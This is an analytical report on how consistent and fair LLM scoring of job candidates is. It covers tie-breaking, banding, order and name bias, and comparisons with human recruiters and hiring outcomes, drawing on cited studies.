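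*RecruitBench*, a Stanford student project by Sood, gives a reason to set a separate cutoff for each job. Recruiters submitted 1,594 candidates for 18 jobs at startups, and the share who reached an interview ranged from 11.8% to 52.7% from job to job. A cutoff tuned to the overall interview rate of 31% would pass too many people for some of these jobs and too few for others.

This method can't separate applicants for a single job, because subtracting and dividing by the same numbers leaves their order unchanged. It helps when an employer has to compare across groups, for instance when candidates answered different interview questions and the model scores one question more harshly than another. But it also removes real differences between groups. If one job attracts a much stronger pool, its average applicant still gets the same standardized score as the average applicant for any other job.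 In a group of five, one unusual score can also shift the average and standard deviation considerably.

US law limits the choice of groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Before the act, the US Employment Service converted scores on a general aptitude test into percentiles within racial groups. The ban doesn't mention grouping by job, level or question type.

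### How wide a band should be

Personnel psychologists use a statistical version of bands, called banding, for employment tests. It treats two scores as tied if the gap between them could easily be measurement error. For a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.75, the calculation is:

standard error of measurement = 10 × √(1 − 0.75) = 5

standard error of a difference = 5 × √2 = 7.1

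band width = 1.96 × 7.1 = 13.9

The √2 accounts for the error in both scores, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. Two people with the same stable score would therefore get scores less than 14 points apart about 95% of the time.

If the top score is 90, everyone with at least a 77 counts as tied with the top scorer. In a fixed system, the next band starts at 76. In a sliding system, the band moves down whenever the employer hires the top scorer. If the next-highest score is 86, the band then reaches down to 73.

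Banding shows how poorly bunched scores separate candidates, though it doesn't spread the scores out. In the invented example with five candidates and four screens, the bunched and spread screens both had a standard error of 4 points, which gives a band width of 11. The spread screen's stable scores range from 50 to 90 and fall into three bands. The bunched screen's range from 66 to 74 and all fall into one band, so the employer knows that a single run can't separate these candidates.

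Using the same band width across the whole scale is appropriate only if errors are equally large at every level. Pagan and colleagues found that scores varied more among high-fit candidates (standard deviations of about 1.7 to 2.3) than among moderate-fit ones (1.1 to 1.4). They suggest that subtle differences between strong CVs are harder for models to judge. If so, the band would need to be wider at the top. But the moderate-fit CVs averaged only 1.95 on a scale that starts at 1, so their scores had little room to vary. The standard deviations probably also include real differences between candidates.

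### Is it wrong to ignore a ten-point gap?

The psychologist Frank Schmidt argued in 1991 that all banding procedures are logically flawed. For example, banding can treat scores of 90 and 77 as equal because the difference isn't statistically significant, but treat 77 and 76 as different.

A gap can also be informative even if it is not statistically significant. The table uses the same test as above and assumes stable scores and errors both follow bell curves.

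| Gap between two scores | Expected gap in stable scores | Chance that the higher scorer has the higher stable score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 points | 3.75 | 73% |
| 10 points | 7.5 | 89% |
| 14 points | 10.5 | 96% |

Two candidates who score 10 points apart share a band, but the higher scorer has an 89% chance of having the higher stable score. If an employer picked between them at random instead of always taking the higher scorer, the chosen candidate's stable score would be 3.75 points lower on average.

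Supporters of banding reply that every cutoff separates people with nearly equal scores, and that a sliding band avoids some arbitrary boundaries. They also point out that a test measures only part of what makes a good employee, so an employer can gain more from other evidence, such as a work sample, than it loses by ignoring a few points. That reply is convincing only if the employer collects the other evidence. An employer that breaks ties by application date discards information from the test without replacing it.

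The reply is stronger for resume screens than for well-validated tests, because the 89% figure concerns stable scores, and a model's stable score for a resume may be a poor predictor of job performance.

Banding also led to lawsuits over whether it violates the 1991 ban on adjusting scores. In a 2001 case about promotions in Chicago's fire department, the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that putting everyone's scores into the same bands is not by itself such an adjustment. It added that banding would count as an adjustment if it were adopted to make one racial group's scores look higher. An employer that chose among tied candidates by race or sex would face a separate legal risk.

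### Finer scores from the same model

Employers who need finer distinctions between candidates can change how the model produces its scores. Defining the points on the scale in writing is the easiest option, but it didn't stop the scores from bunching in the experiment by Cao and colleagues.

Another option is a wider scale. *When Does Widening the Scale Help?* (2026) reports that going from 5 points to 50 improved the rank correlation with true quality in 84% of conditions, in one case from 0.55 to 0.93. But this was a simulation with no real model judgments, and its design almost guarantees the result. It assumes that the judge's internal estimate always puts the items in the right order and that rounding to a whole score hides part of that order, so adding scale points has to restore it. Real models don't always behave this way. GPT-4o printed slightly more tied scores on a 99-point scale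 than on a nine-point one.

The best-supported option is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. Wang and colleagues found this average more accurate than the single most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and task. The table shows how often each method identified the better of two chatbot responses on RewardBench, a standard test set, when the model scored the responses separately. A tie counts as half right.

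| Model and prompt | Most likely score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanation first | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o, no explanation | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation first | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no explanation | 72.2% | 79.3% |

The average helped more when the model didn't explain itself first. An employer could therefore ask for the score before the explanation, although an explanation written afterwards may not give the real reasons for the score.

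The average doesn't need many decimals. When Wang and colleagues rounded GPT-4o's averages to whole numbers on the 99-point scale, only 3% of pairs tied, compared with 20% for the most likely score. For those tied pairs, the unrounded average was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, so rounding lost almost no accuracy.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested whether averaging makes scores agree with direct comparisons. A conflict occurs when, for example, a model gives one response a higher score but prefers the other when it sees both. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, averaging over a finer scale cut conflicts from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Part of that drop is less impressive than it looks. Equal scores also count as a conflict if the model prefers one response in the comparison, and breaking such ties at random would remove about half of those conflicts.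 (It would create new ones where the comparison was a tie too.)

The method has an optional tolerance, which treats two averages as tied if they differ by no more than a chosen amount. The default is zero, but the paper recommends a small positive value.

Neither study involved job candidates. Not every AI company gives its customers the probabilities, but an employer without them can approximate the average by sampling the score many times, at a higher cost. Averaging also can't separate two candidates if the model assigns them the same probabilities.

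### Scoring candidates side by side

To separate ten near-identical scores, Cao and colleagues showed the interviewing model up to ten anonymized transcripts together. In a new prompt, they told it to look for concrete differences, such as a missed edge case or an unsupported claim, and to give equal scores only if the answers were indistinguishable. For a second pool of 32 candidates, too many for one prompt, they repeated this three times with different batches and averaged the scores.

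If candidates were still tied, another prompt forced the model to rank them without ties. The software then spread out their scores, keeping each below the next higher score. For example, three candidates tied at 8.0 might be given 8.0, 8.2 and 8.4 if the next score is 8.5. A recruiter who saw only the final list couldn't tell that these gaps came from a forced ranking.

The candidates were language models, so Cao and colleagues could check whether the high scorers were useful. They formed a team from the four highest scorers and tested it on math, factual questions and coding, using four ways of combining the models' work. In the pool of ten, this team beat the average of five randomly chosen teams in 9 of 12 tests, and all three losses were in coding. In the pool of 32, the top four did so in only 6 of 12.

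Of all the selection methods tested, this one was best at keeping deliberately misaligned models off the team, so the scores had some value. The four best individuals also don't necessarily make the best team. But these results don't show that the side-by-side step helped, since that would require comparing its choices with those from the original scores.

Smaller batches may work better than one long list. Sood had GPT-5.2 rate up to 18 jobs for each candidate, either all in one prompt or in batches of six. With batches, the share of known good matches that passed the cutoff rose from 24% to 51%, while the share of passing jobs that were good matches stayed at about 28%. The gain may not carry over to screening, where the model would rate many candidates for one job.

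If the model scores candidates relative to others in the same batch, an average candidate in a weak batch can get a higher score than a good candidate in a strong one. Repeating the scoring with new batches or using a tournament reduces this error.

### Listwise tournaments

*Agentic AI for Human Resources* (Yuksel, Anees and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks many small groups of candidates and combines the results. A group usually has five to ten candidates, and the model lists them from strongest to weakest without explaining its choices. One ranking of ten candidates contains 45 pairwise comparisons, so the system needs far fewer prompts than comparing each pair separately.

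The system combines the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which assigns each candidate a positive strength. The chance that a candidate comes first in a group is:

chance of coming first = candidate's strength ÷ sum of all strengths in the group

The same formula then applies to second place among the remaining candidates. If Asha has a strength of 4, Bruno 2 and Carla 1, Asha comes first with probability 4/7. Bruno then beats Carla with probability 2/3, so the order Asha, Bruno, Carla has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. The software estimates the strengths that make all the observed rankings most probable. Because it treats each ranking as noisy, it can handle contradictions, such as Asha beating Bruno, Bruno beating Carla and Carla beating Asha.

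After each round, the system picks the next group to gain as much information as possible, for example by including candidates near the line between shortlist and rejection. This uses model calls where an error would affect a decision.

The evidence for the tournament is thin. Yuksel and colleagues ran 30 rounds on one pool of real candidates and compared the result with a ranking by human experts. They used NDCG, which gives the most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best values during the run were between 0.51 and 0.57, depending on how much of the list they counted. We can't easily tell whether 0.57 is good without the value for a random order or for ordinary separate scores. The system also rewrote its scoring criteria in every round, so the improvement over time may not have come from the tournament.

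They also report that the ranking changed less with each round, which shows that it settled but not that the final order was right.

In a separate check, 87% of the system's low, medium or high ratings were within one level of a human expert's. This is a weak test on a three-level scale, because two raters choosing levels at random would agree this closely 78% of the time, and a system that always answered "medium" would do so every time.

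### The order of the resumes

When a method shows several candidates together, their order can change the result. Roy and colleagues showed their four models pairs of resumes, and all four chose the stronger resume significantly more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

With these two models, the stronger resume won less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker one was then more likely to win, but this doesn't follow, because the models could also declare a tie.

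They also showed the models four resumes in all 24 possible orders. The strongest resume was most likely to win when it came last, and less likely the earlier it appeared.

*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite, that many models do better when the matching resume is near the front of the list. Its proposed system therefore starts by sorting resumes by word similarity to the job, so that likely matches come early. This could help on average, but candidates whose resumes use unusual wording would be placed further back, where the model's preference for the front would disadvantage them again.

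*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested other kinds of choices, with up to 160 options. The right answers were spread evenly over the list, but the models' choices shifted towards the front as the list grew. Reversing the option numbers showed that this was mainly due to the order of the options, not their numbering. Roy and colleagues used only two or four resumes, which may partly explain why they saw an advantage for the last place, but their models and tasks were also different. An employer can't assume a bias in either direction and has to test its own prompt.

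*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that listing the same candidates in six different orders markedly changed the chance that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 chose a particular one. The researchers had designed the prompts to give even odds, yet GPT-4 was often almost certain to choose or reject that candidate.

Scoring candidates separately removes the effect of the other resumes, but not the effect of order within a resume. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) had models give ratings from 1 to 5 to people described by the same adjectives in different orders. In 59% of pairs, Gemini gave the higher score to the person whose negative traits came first, and in 1.5% it gave the higher score to the other person.

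When a model compares two candidates, the usual remedy for order bias is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. *TrustJudge* keeps more information by adding up each verdict's probabilities from both orders. The numbers below are invented.

| Order shown | Asha better | Bruno better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha, then Bruno | 30% | 60% | 10% |
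| Bruno, then Asha | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The printed verdicts favor whoever came second, so the usual method records a tie. The averaged probabilities favor Asha slightly.

In the *TrustJudge* experiments, combining probabilities or using a related tie-breaking method cut contradictions within sets of responses from 15.22% to 4.40%. Most of the original contradictions involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. This pattern can be reasonable. With a band width of 14, for example, a 90 ties with an 80 and an 80 ties with a 70, but a 90 beats a 70. Some of the removed "contradictions" may therefore have accurately reflected small differences.

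Trying every order is impractical for longer lists, since ten resumes can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. If the software moves the first resume to the end after every prompt, ten prompts put each resume in each position once.

### When a forced difference is false precision

Most of these methods produce fewer ties, but if two candidates are equally good, a gap between their scores is false precision.

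Many models already choose a winner between equal candidates, and how often they do so depends on the job. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, GPT-5 declined to choose in 98% of equal pairs of software engineers but 84% of equal pairs of nurse practitioners. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 72% and 46%. A prompt that discourages ties would probably make models decline less often.

Noise alone can make a ranking of equal candidates look convincing. If ten people have the same stable score and the error has a standard deviation of 5 points, their scores will span about 15 points on average. A 14-point band is calculated for comparing two people chosen in advance, so it is too narrow for comparing the best of ten with the worst. A band would have to be about 22 points wide to hold all ten 95% of the time.

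Some forced differences are real, though, and the weighted average often reveals one between two responses with the same printed score. An employer with one opening and two apparently equal candidates has to choose somehow, so even a weak signal can be better than none.

That argument fails if the forced choice depends on something irrelevant, such as resume order or demographic details. When Castleman and colleagues didn't let the models decline to choose, several chose White men less often than other equally qualified candidates, although GPT-5's choices were nearly even. For candidates who are truly tied, a random draw would be fairer than a model influenced by irrelevant details.

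An employer can measure how much of the separation is false with a version of the equal-pairs test.

1. Take 20 resumes and reword each one without changing any facts.
2. Put the original and the reworded copy in different batches, so that the model can't recognize them as the same person.
3. Run the full scoring process, including any forced tie-breaks, with the resumes in random order.
4. Record the gap between the two scores for each person.
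5. Find the gap that 19 of the 20 pairs don't exceed, and treat smaller gaps between real candidates as ties.

If that gap is 12 points and most applicants' scores lie within 10 points of one another, the new method has spread out the scores but still doesn't distinguish the candidates. The employer should then show the recruiter a group of tied candidates instead of a numbered list. The estimate is rough with only 20 pairs, and the same caution about comparing the best of many candidates with the worst applies here.

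## How model scores compare with human screeners and hiring outcomes

When a model can't distinguish between two candidates, the employer can leave the choice to a recruiter. But recruiters' judgments are noisy too, so a model's errors have to be compared with theirs. Comparing what happens to the candidates each selects is a better test.

### How far human screeners agree

Much of the research on human reliability concerns interviews. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Howes and Weyhrauch, 2013) pooled 125 estimates of how well interviewers agree, covering 32,428 people. Average reliability was 0.74 when the interviewers sat on the same panel and 0.44 when they met the candidate separately. Panel members hear the same answers, but a candidate may perform better in one separate interview than in another, so the lower figure is the better guide to how a different interviewer would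 have rated the candidate.

Interviews are more reliable when they use fixed questions and scoring rules. Judge, Higgins and Cable cite an older review of 111 studies that put reliability at 0.59 for highly structured one-on-one interviews and 0.37 for unstructured ones.

Some of the most detailed figures on resume screening come from companies. Lerner and Bergman's *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?* describes an experiment by interviewing.io, which runs mock technical interviews, and the research lab Learning Collider. In the experiment, 76 technical recruiters each judged about 30 engineers' resumes. Two recruiters who saw the same resume agreed on whether to interview the person 64% of the time. The recruiters said yes to 62% of candidates, so two people answering at random at that rate would agree 53% of the time. Two recruiters' estimates of the same candidate's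 chance of passing a technical interview differed by 41 percentage points on average.

Kickresume, which sells resume tools, found better agreement among six recruiters who judged the same 100 resume-job pairs. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49. The same formula gives about 0.24 for interviewing.io's figures. Kickresume also showed recruiters some applications twice without telling them. They usually repeated a rejection, but only 40% of the candidates they considered suitable got a yes both times. The post gives few details of the method, so these figures are rough.

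*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) compared how people and models graded application essays for a teaching fellowship in Ghana on a scale from 1 to 5. Two people gave an essay the same grade 44% of the time, while GPT-4 repeated its own grade about 80% of the time. This comparison favors GPT-4, because it was compared with itself while each person was compared with someone else. Different models disagreed on up to 58% of grades, about as often as two people did.

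### Three recruiters and three models

In *Signal or Noise?*, Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) had three recruitment experts and three models score ten copies of one resume from 0 to 100 for a product manager job. When given only the job description, the experts gave average scores of 42.5, 60.0 and 62.5. The first column below shows the models' averages under the same condition, and the other columns show the results when the prompt also described the company.

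| Model | Job description only | With a multinational's profile | With a startup's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 69.4 | 66.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT | 50.5 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| Gemini | 72.8 | 76.7 | 73.6 |

The experts' scores differed from one another by up to 20 points, and the models' scores by up to 22. The paper reports that the experts consistently gave lower scores than the models, but in the first column GPT gave the resume a lower score than two of the three experts did.

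GPT's score rose by about 26 points. Varshney and Ganuthula interpret this as adaptation to the company, even though the rise was nearly the same for two companies that supposedly wanted different people. The prompt also had the model score all ten resumes in one chat, so the scores were not independent, and a chance difference between chats could explain some of the rise.

The experts may have disagreed because each had to invent a marking scheme. For the startup, one put 75% of the weight on experience and 25% on industry fit. Another always gave 45% to work experience and 35% to skills. The second expert also gave every candidate a 0 in some later rounds, perhaps from fatigue, so human screeners can produce false zeros too. The study had too few raters, and only ten resumes per condition, to show whether models are generally more lenient than recruiters.

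### Why agreement with recruiters is a weak standard

If human ratings are noisy, even an excellent model can't agree with them closely. Suppose a model perfectly captures what interviewers' ratings have in common. Its expected correlation with a single interviewer is then:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the interviewer's ratings)

If a single interviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.44, a model's scores can be expected to correlate with them at no more than 0.66, the square root of the reliability. Averaging the ratings of four separate interviewers would raise the reliability to 0.76 and the limit to 0.87. A vendor that reports a correlation with human ratings should also report how many people rated each candidate and how well they agreed.

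A model can be more accurate than recruiters and still look worse than another recruiter when judged by how often it agrees with them. Lerner and Bergman compared the recruiters' decisions with whether each engineer passed a first mock interview, and the decisions were right 55% of the time. A model that predicted every result correctly would therefore agree with the recruiters on 55% of candidates, while two recruiters agreed with each other on 64%.

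(One mock interview is itself a noisy measure of skill, which limits how accurate anyone could be. Still, engineers whom recruiters gave at most a 5% chance of passing did pass 47% of the time, and those given at least a 95% chance passed 64% of the time.)

High agreement can also come from shared mistakes. Recruiters in that experiment were 35% more likely to pick someone who had worked at a top technology company. They usually gave a missing skill as their reason for rejecting a candidate, but the lack of a famous employer predicted rejections better. A model that favored famous employers would agree with these recruiters more often, whether or not it chose better engineers. Kickresume tested a commercial matching tool and found an average kappa of 0.45 with the recruiters. This measures only how much their answers agreed, so it does not establish Kickresume's conclusion that AI is as good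 as human recruiters.

### Teacher recruitment with GPT-4

Awuah and colleagues followed 697 applicants to the end of the hiring process. Each applicant wrote six essays, and those with a total grade of at least 18 out of 30 could attend an in-person assessment. People and GPT-4 both graded every application, and the researchers randomly chose whether the human or GPT-4 grades would count.

1. In the human-only group, people graded without help.
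2. In the AI-only group, GPT-4's grades alone decided who advanced.
3. In the advice group, a person entered a grade, saw GPT-4's grade, and then entered a final one.

Other staff, not GPT-4, ran the assessment day that determined who was hired. They didn't know which group an applicant was in. The day included a mock lesson, a group activity, a problem-solving exercise and an interview, and applicants who averaged at least 50 out of 100 received an offer.

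The table gives the human-only rates and adds the estimated effects to get the rates for the other groups.

| Share of applicants who | Human only | AI only | Human with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the cutoff | 59.3% | 88.8% | 65.3% |
| Attended the assessment | 28.4% | 46.8% | 33.4% |
| Received an offer | 20.6% | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| Accepted the offer | 14.9% | 25.8% | 16.8% |

Full automation raised the share hired by 10.9 percentage points, or 73%. Much of this increase may have come from leniency, because GPT-4 passed far more people. In the human-only group, about 35% of those who reached the cutoff got an offer. If the extra people GPT-4 passed had been equally good, the higher pass rate alone would account for about 10 of the 17 percentage points by which offers rose. The organization could have got some of that gain by lowering its own cutoff, but the experiment didn't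 test this.

The gain also depended on the organization having room to assess more people. A similar share of attendees took the job in both groups, 52% in the human-only group and 55% in the AI-only group. The organization leaves places empty when it can't find enough good candidates, so more assessments meant more teachers. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would benefit less.

But leniency can't explain all of GPT-4's advantage. When Awuah and colleagues compared only the top-ranked applicants in each group, those GPT-4 ranked highest still got more offers. Among the top 30, the offer rate was 31% in the human-only group and about 25 percentage points higher in the AI-only group. GPT-4's grades also predicted assessment scores better than the human grades did. The samples were small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but GPT-4 seems to have ranked these applicants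 better than the human screeners did.

Advice from the same model had little effect, mainly because the graders rarely took it. When their first grade differed from GPT-4's, their final grade still differed 81% of the time. They were much more willing to lower a grade than to raise one, which removed most of the effect of GPT-4's leniency. Grading with advice also took 13% to 17% longer. The estimated gain of 1.9 points in hiring could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a gain as large as 8 points. The experiment therefore shows that advice did less than automation, but it does not rule out a useful effect.

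About 60% of applicants submitted at least one AI-written essay. Human graders were more skeptical of these essays and overrode GPT-4 on them more often, although the grading rules didn't mention AI use.

### Interviews led by AI

Two large experiments tested AI as an interviewer rather than as a scorer. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) studied applicants for entry-level customer service jobs. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), 48 job postings in the Philippines drew 70,884 applications. After an initial screening, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to an AI voice agent, a human interviewer or a choice between the two.

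In Jabarian and Henkel's study, the AI only conducted the interviews. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions based on the conversation and a standardized test. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that people interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days, all in relative terms. The study found no loss of productivity among those hired.

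Their explanation is that many human interviewers cover different topics with different candidates, which makes the evidence less reliable before anyone scores it. The AI interviewed more consistently while still responding to what each candidate said, and it collected more job-relevant information. If that is right, an employer could make the evidence more reliable by improving the interviews and leave the scoring to people.

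The AI had a larger role in the other experiment, *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025). About 37,000 people applied for a junior developer job. In the traditional group, recruiters chose finalists with the help of a resume score. In the other group, an AI interviewed applicants and rated each skill at one of four levels. Recruiters used the AI's report and the interview recording and transcript to choose finalists. Human interviewers then made the hiring decisions without knowing which group a finalist came from.

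In the AI group, 19 finalists (54%) passed, compared with 12 (34%) in the traditional group. Each group had only 35 finalists and the standard error is 12 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to more than 40 points. Two of the researchers also work for micro1, the company that makes the interviewer.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that the AI's ratings were accurate. Recruiters in the AI group could use an interview of up to 45 minutes, while the others had a resume. The interview also filtered applicants by motivation, since only 24% of those invited completed it. A human interview of the same length might have helped as much, but it would have cost much more.

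### Recruiters and AI scoring the same interviews

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. All four recruiters rated a sample of 100 candidates, and their scores had a correlation of 0.66. A year later, the researchers used LinkedIn to check whether applicants had changed jobs or roles, whether the unemployed had found work, and how senior their positions were. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of these outcomes as the recruiters' scores.

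The recruiters showed several of the faults this report describes in models. They used a narrow range of scores, and their rating of the first answer influenced their ratings of later answers, much like a halo effect. Their scores also varied with the time of day. The AI spread its scores more widely and rated each answer more independently of the others.

These results don't carry over directly to a chatbot with a scoring prompt. The tool uses RoBERTa, an older language model that analyzes text but doesn't write replies, and a scoring model trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. Training on so many raters may have averaged out some of their individual errors, an advantage a general chatbot doesn't automatically have.

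The outcomes are also indirect, since getting a new job within a year isn't the same as performing well in the advertised one. Most Fortune 100 companies use this tool's platform, so the same tool may have scored some applicants when they applied elsewhere. That could make its scores look more predictive than they are, although the study doesn't show how often it happened.

### Predicting who gets an interview

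RecruitBench, Sood's dataset of candidates for startup jobs, is a more direct test of a current type of LLM screen. Its accuracy measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen candidate who reached an interview has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method, tested on 470 candidates | AUC |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.545 |
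| GPT-5.2 with a basic prompt | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.2 with similar candidates who were accepted before | 0.630 |
| GPT-5.2 with a description of the hiring manager's preferences | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.2 with both | 0.685 |

The best method ranked the wrong candidate higher in nearly a third of such pairs. The task was hard because professional recruiters had already screened every candidate, leaving few easy rejections. On 26 synthetic resumes, the same method scored 0.980. Tests on constructed resumes, including the pairs described earlier, can therefore make a screening method look much better than it would on a real shortlist.

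With 470 candidates, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the ranking of methods with similar AUCs is uncertain. Sood also calculated AUC across all 18 jobs together. Some companies interviewed a much larger share of their candidates than others, so a model could raise its AUC by giving lower scores for jobs at the stricter companies, even if it couldn't distinguish between applicants for the same job.

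RecruitBench uses the company's decision to interview a candidate as its outcome, so it partly measures agreement with human judgment. It can't show whether the candidates GPT-5.2 rated highly would have done the job well.

### Better hires on average, arbitrary decisions for individuals

A noisy score can improve hiring because random errors partly cancel out over an employer's many decisions. Suppose an employer selects the top 20% of a large pool by score, and both scores and fitness for the job follow bell curves. The table compares a random draw with two scores of different accuracy. The "strong" candidate is one standard deviation above average in fitness for the job, and the "weak" candidate is one standard deviation below.

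| Correlation between score and fitness | Average fitness of those selected | Strong candidate's chance | Weak candidate's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random draw) | Same as the pool | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 standard deviations above | 29% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.84 standard deviations above | 38% | 4% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the strong candidate is more than twice as likely to be selected as the weak one, which benefits the employer. The screen still rejects the strong candidate 71% of the time. Some of those rejections are unavoidable because only 20% of applicants can be selected, but many of the places go to people less suited to the job.

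The errors don't cancel out for a candidate who applies once. Dmitri, whose stable score was just below the cutoff, could pass by luck while someone just above it failed. The employer may still hire better people on average than before, but it has treated these two candidates unfairly.

Human screening has the same problem, since a candidate rejected by one interviewer might have passed with another. Replacing both interviewers with a more accurate model would reduce the number of such errors, but it would not give the people still on the wrong side of the cutoff a better reason for their rejection.

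## What unreliable scores do to fairness and to audits

An employer treats a candidate arbitrarily if a second run on the same resume could have changed the decision. The employer disadvantages a group if its screen scores people lower because of their race, sex or caste, or because of a trait correlated with them. A screen can have either fault without the other. A lottery is arbitrary but treats groups alike on average, while a model that gives a resume the same score on every run can still take five points off every woman's score.

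Rescoring the same person reveals the first fault, and comparing many people reveals the second. The two can combine when a model scores one group less reliably than another. Suppose two groups are equally qualified, and each group's stable scores have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The random error has a standard deviation of 5 points in Group A and 15 in Group B, perhaps because Group B's resumes more often have layouts that the software converts badly.

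| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who pass a cutoff of 55 | 91% | 80% |
| Share who pass a cutoff of 85 | 9% | 20% |
| Chance that someone with a stable score of 90 passes a cutoff of 85 | 84% | 63% |

Group B's larger scoring errors push more of its candidates below the low cutoff and lift more of its average candidates above the high one. At the high cutoff, Group B therefore passes twice as often as Group A. Its best candidates still do worse than Group A's, which an audit that compares only pass rates would miss.

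### When only the name changes

Roy and colleagues also tested whether names affect scores. They made 80 versions of each resume with different Indian names. Some surnames were typical of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. They found no significant link between having one of these surnames and the scores or shortlisting decisions.

Some individual scores still differed sharply. The last column of the table gives the score that both names received on the baseline resume, before the researchers edited it.

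| Model and job | Protected-group surname | Other surname | Baseline, both names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, mid-level IT | Pooja Nadar: 55 | Pooja Duraisamy: 78 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, orthopedic surgeon | Rahul Damor: 30 | Rahul Tiwari: 70 | 72 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, senior legal job | Sneha Yadav: 78 | Sneha Jha: 55 | 88 |

The researchers picked out these pairs after the main test, so the pairs can't show that the surnames caused the gaps. With 80 names, 14 jobs and four models, there were thousands of scores, and noise alone could produce large gaps between some of them. Scoring each version 20 times would show whether the surnames or noise caused the gaps. If the gap between the two Poojas disappeared, the remedy would be to average repeated scores. If it remained, the employer should remove names before scoring.

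A second test used first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people, divided by gender. Three of the models showed no significant differences between groups, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. For the same surgeon's resume, for example, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. An employer therefore can't rely on a test of a different model. (In the equal pairs that Castleman and colleagues tested, several models favored other candidates over White men, so the direction of a bias varies too.)

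Stereotypes in a model's writing poorly predict whether its scores differ between groups. When Roy and colleagues asked the four models to invent names for orthopedic surgeons, at most 0.24% of the names were women's. Yet only one of the four had significant group differences in its scores.

### When only languages and hobbies change

Removing names still leaves other clues to a candidate's background. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this with resumes for 100 real job listings in Singapore. For each job they wrote one neutral resume, made 40 copies, and added to each a section with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. For example, one version listed Mandarin and chess, and another Malay and traditional dance. The work experience and education stayed the same.

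Eighteen models scored every resume from 1 to 100. If the extra section made no difference, all 41 resumes for a job would tie for the top score. On average, only about 30% of the marked resumes got that score. Four of the models also scored the resumes with a prompt that told them to give identical candidates identical scores.

| Model | Share at the top score, original prompt | Share at the top score, prompt asking for identical scores |
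|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.5% | 7.0% |

With GPT-5 mini, only about three of the 40 marked resumes reached the top score for a typical job. An employer that interviewed just the top scorers would have turned away the rest over a difference that could be as small as one point. Many ties were the correct result here, although they are usually a fault in a screen.

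The gap between groups was much smaller than the gap between the actual and ideal results. The best-placed group reached the top score about 6 percentage points more often than the worst-placed one, so most of the shortfall was common to all groups. Chinese men still ranked highest on average and Malay women lowest, and the order of the eight groups was moderately consistent across models. Some of the missed top scores may also be noise, because most models scored each resume only once and some give a different score when they rate the same resume again.

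The markers were meant to be irrelevant to the jobs, but they may not be entirely so. A robotics club, for example, could be a sign of technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four models on resumes that differed only in the languages listed. In direct comparisons with the neutral resume, the Mandarin version won most often with all four models, although the gap between the best and worst language ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. None of the job listings required a particular language, but a recruiter might still value Mandarin in a country where most people are ethnically Chinese, so this test doesn't fully separate bias from a guess that the language would be useful.

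Asking the models to explain their scores didn't reliably narrow the gap between groups. The average gap rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points, though some models improved.

### Reviewers who see a biased recommendation

A recruiter who reviews the scores could correct a bias or adopt it. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of people screening resumes. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) cite research with mixed results in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Some of this research found that following an algorithm's advice led employers to better or less conventional applicants, but one study of a large company found that people's judgments were more discriminatory with algorithmic recommendations than without them.

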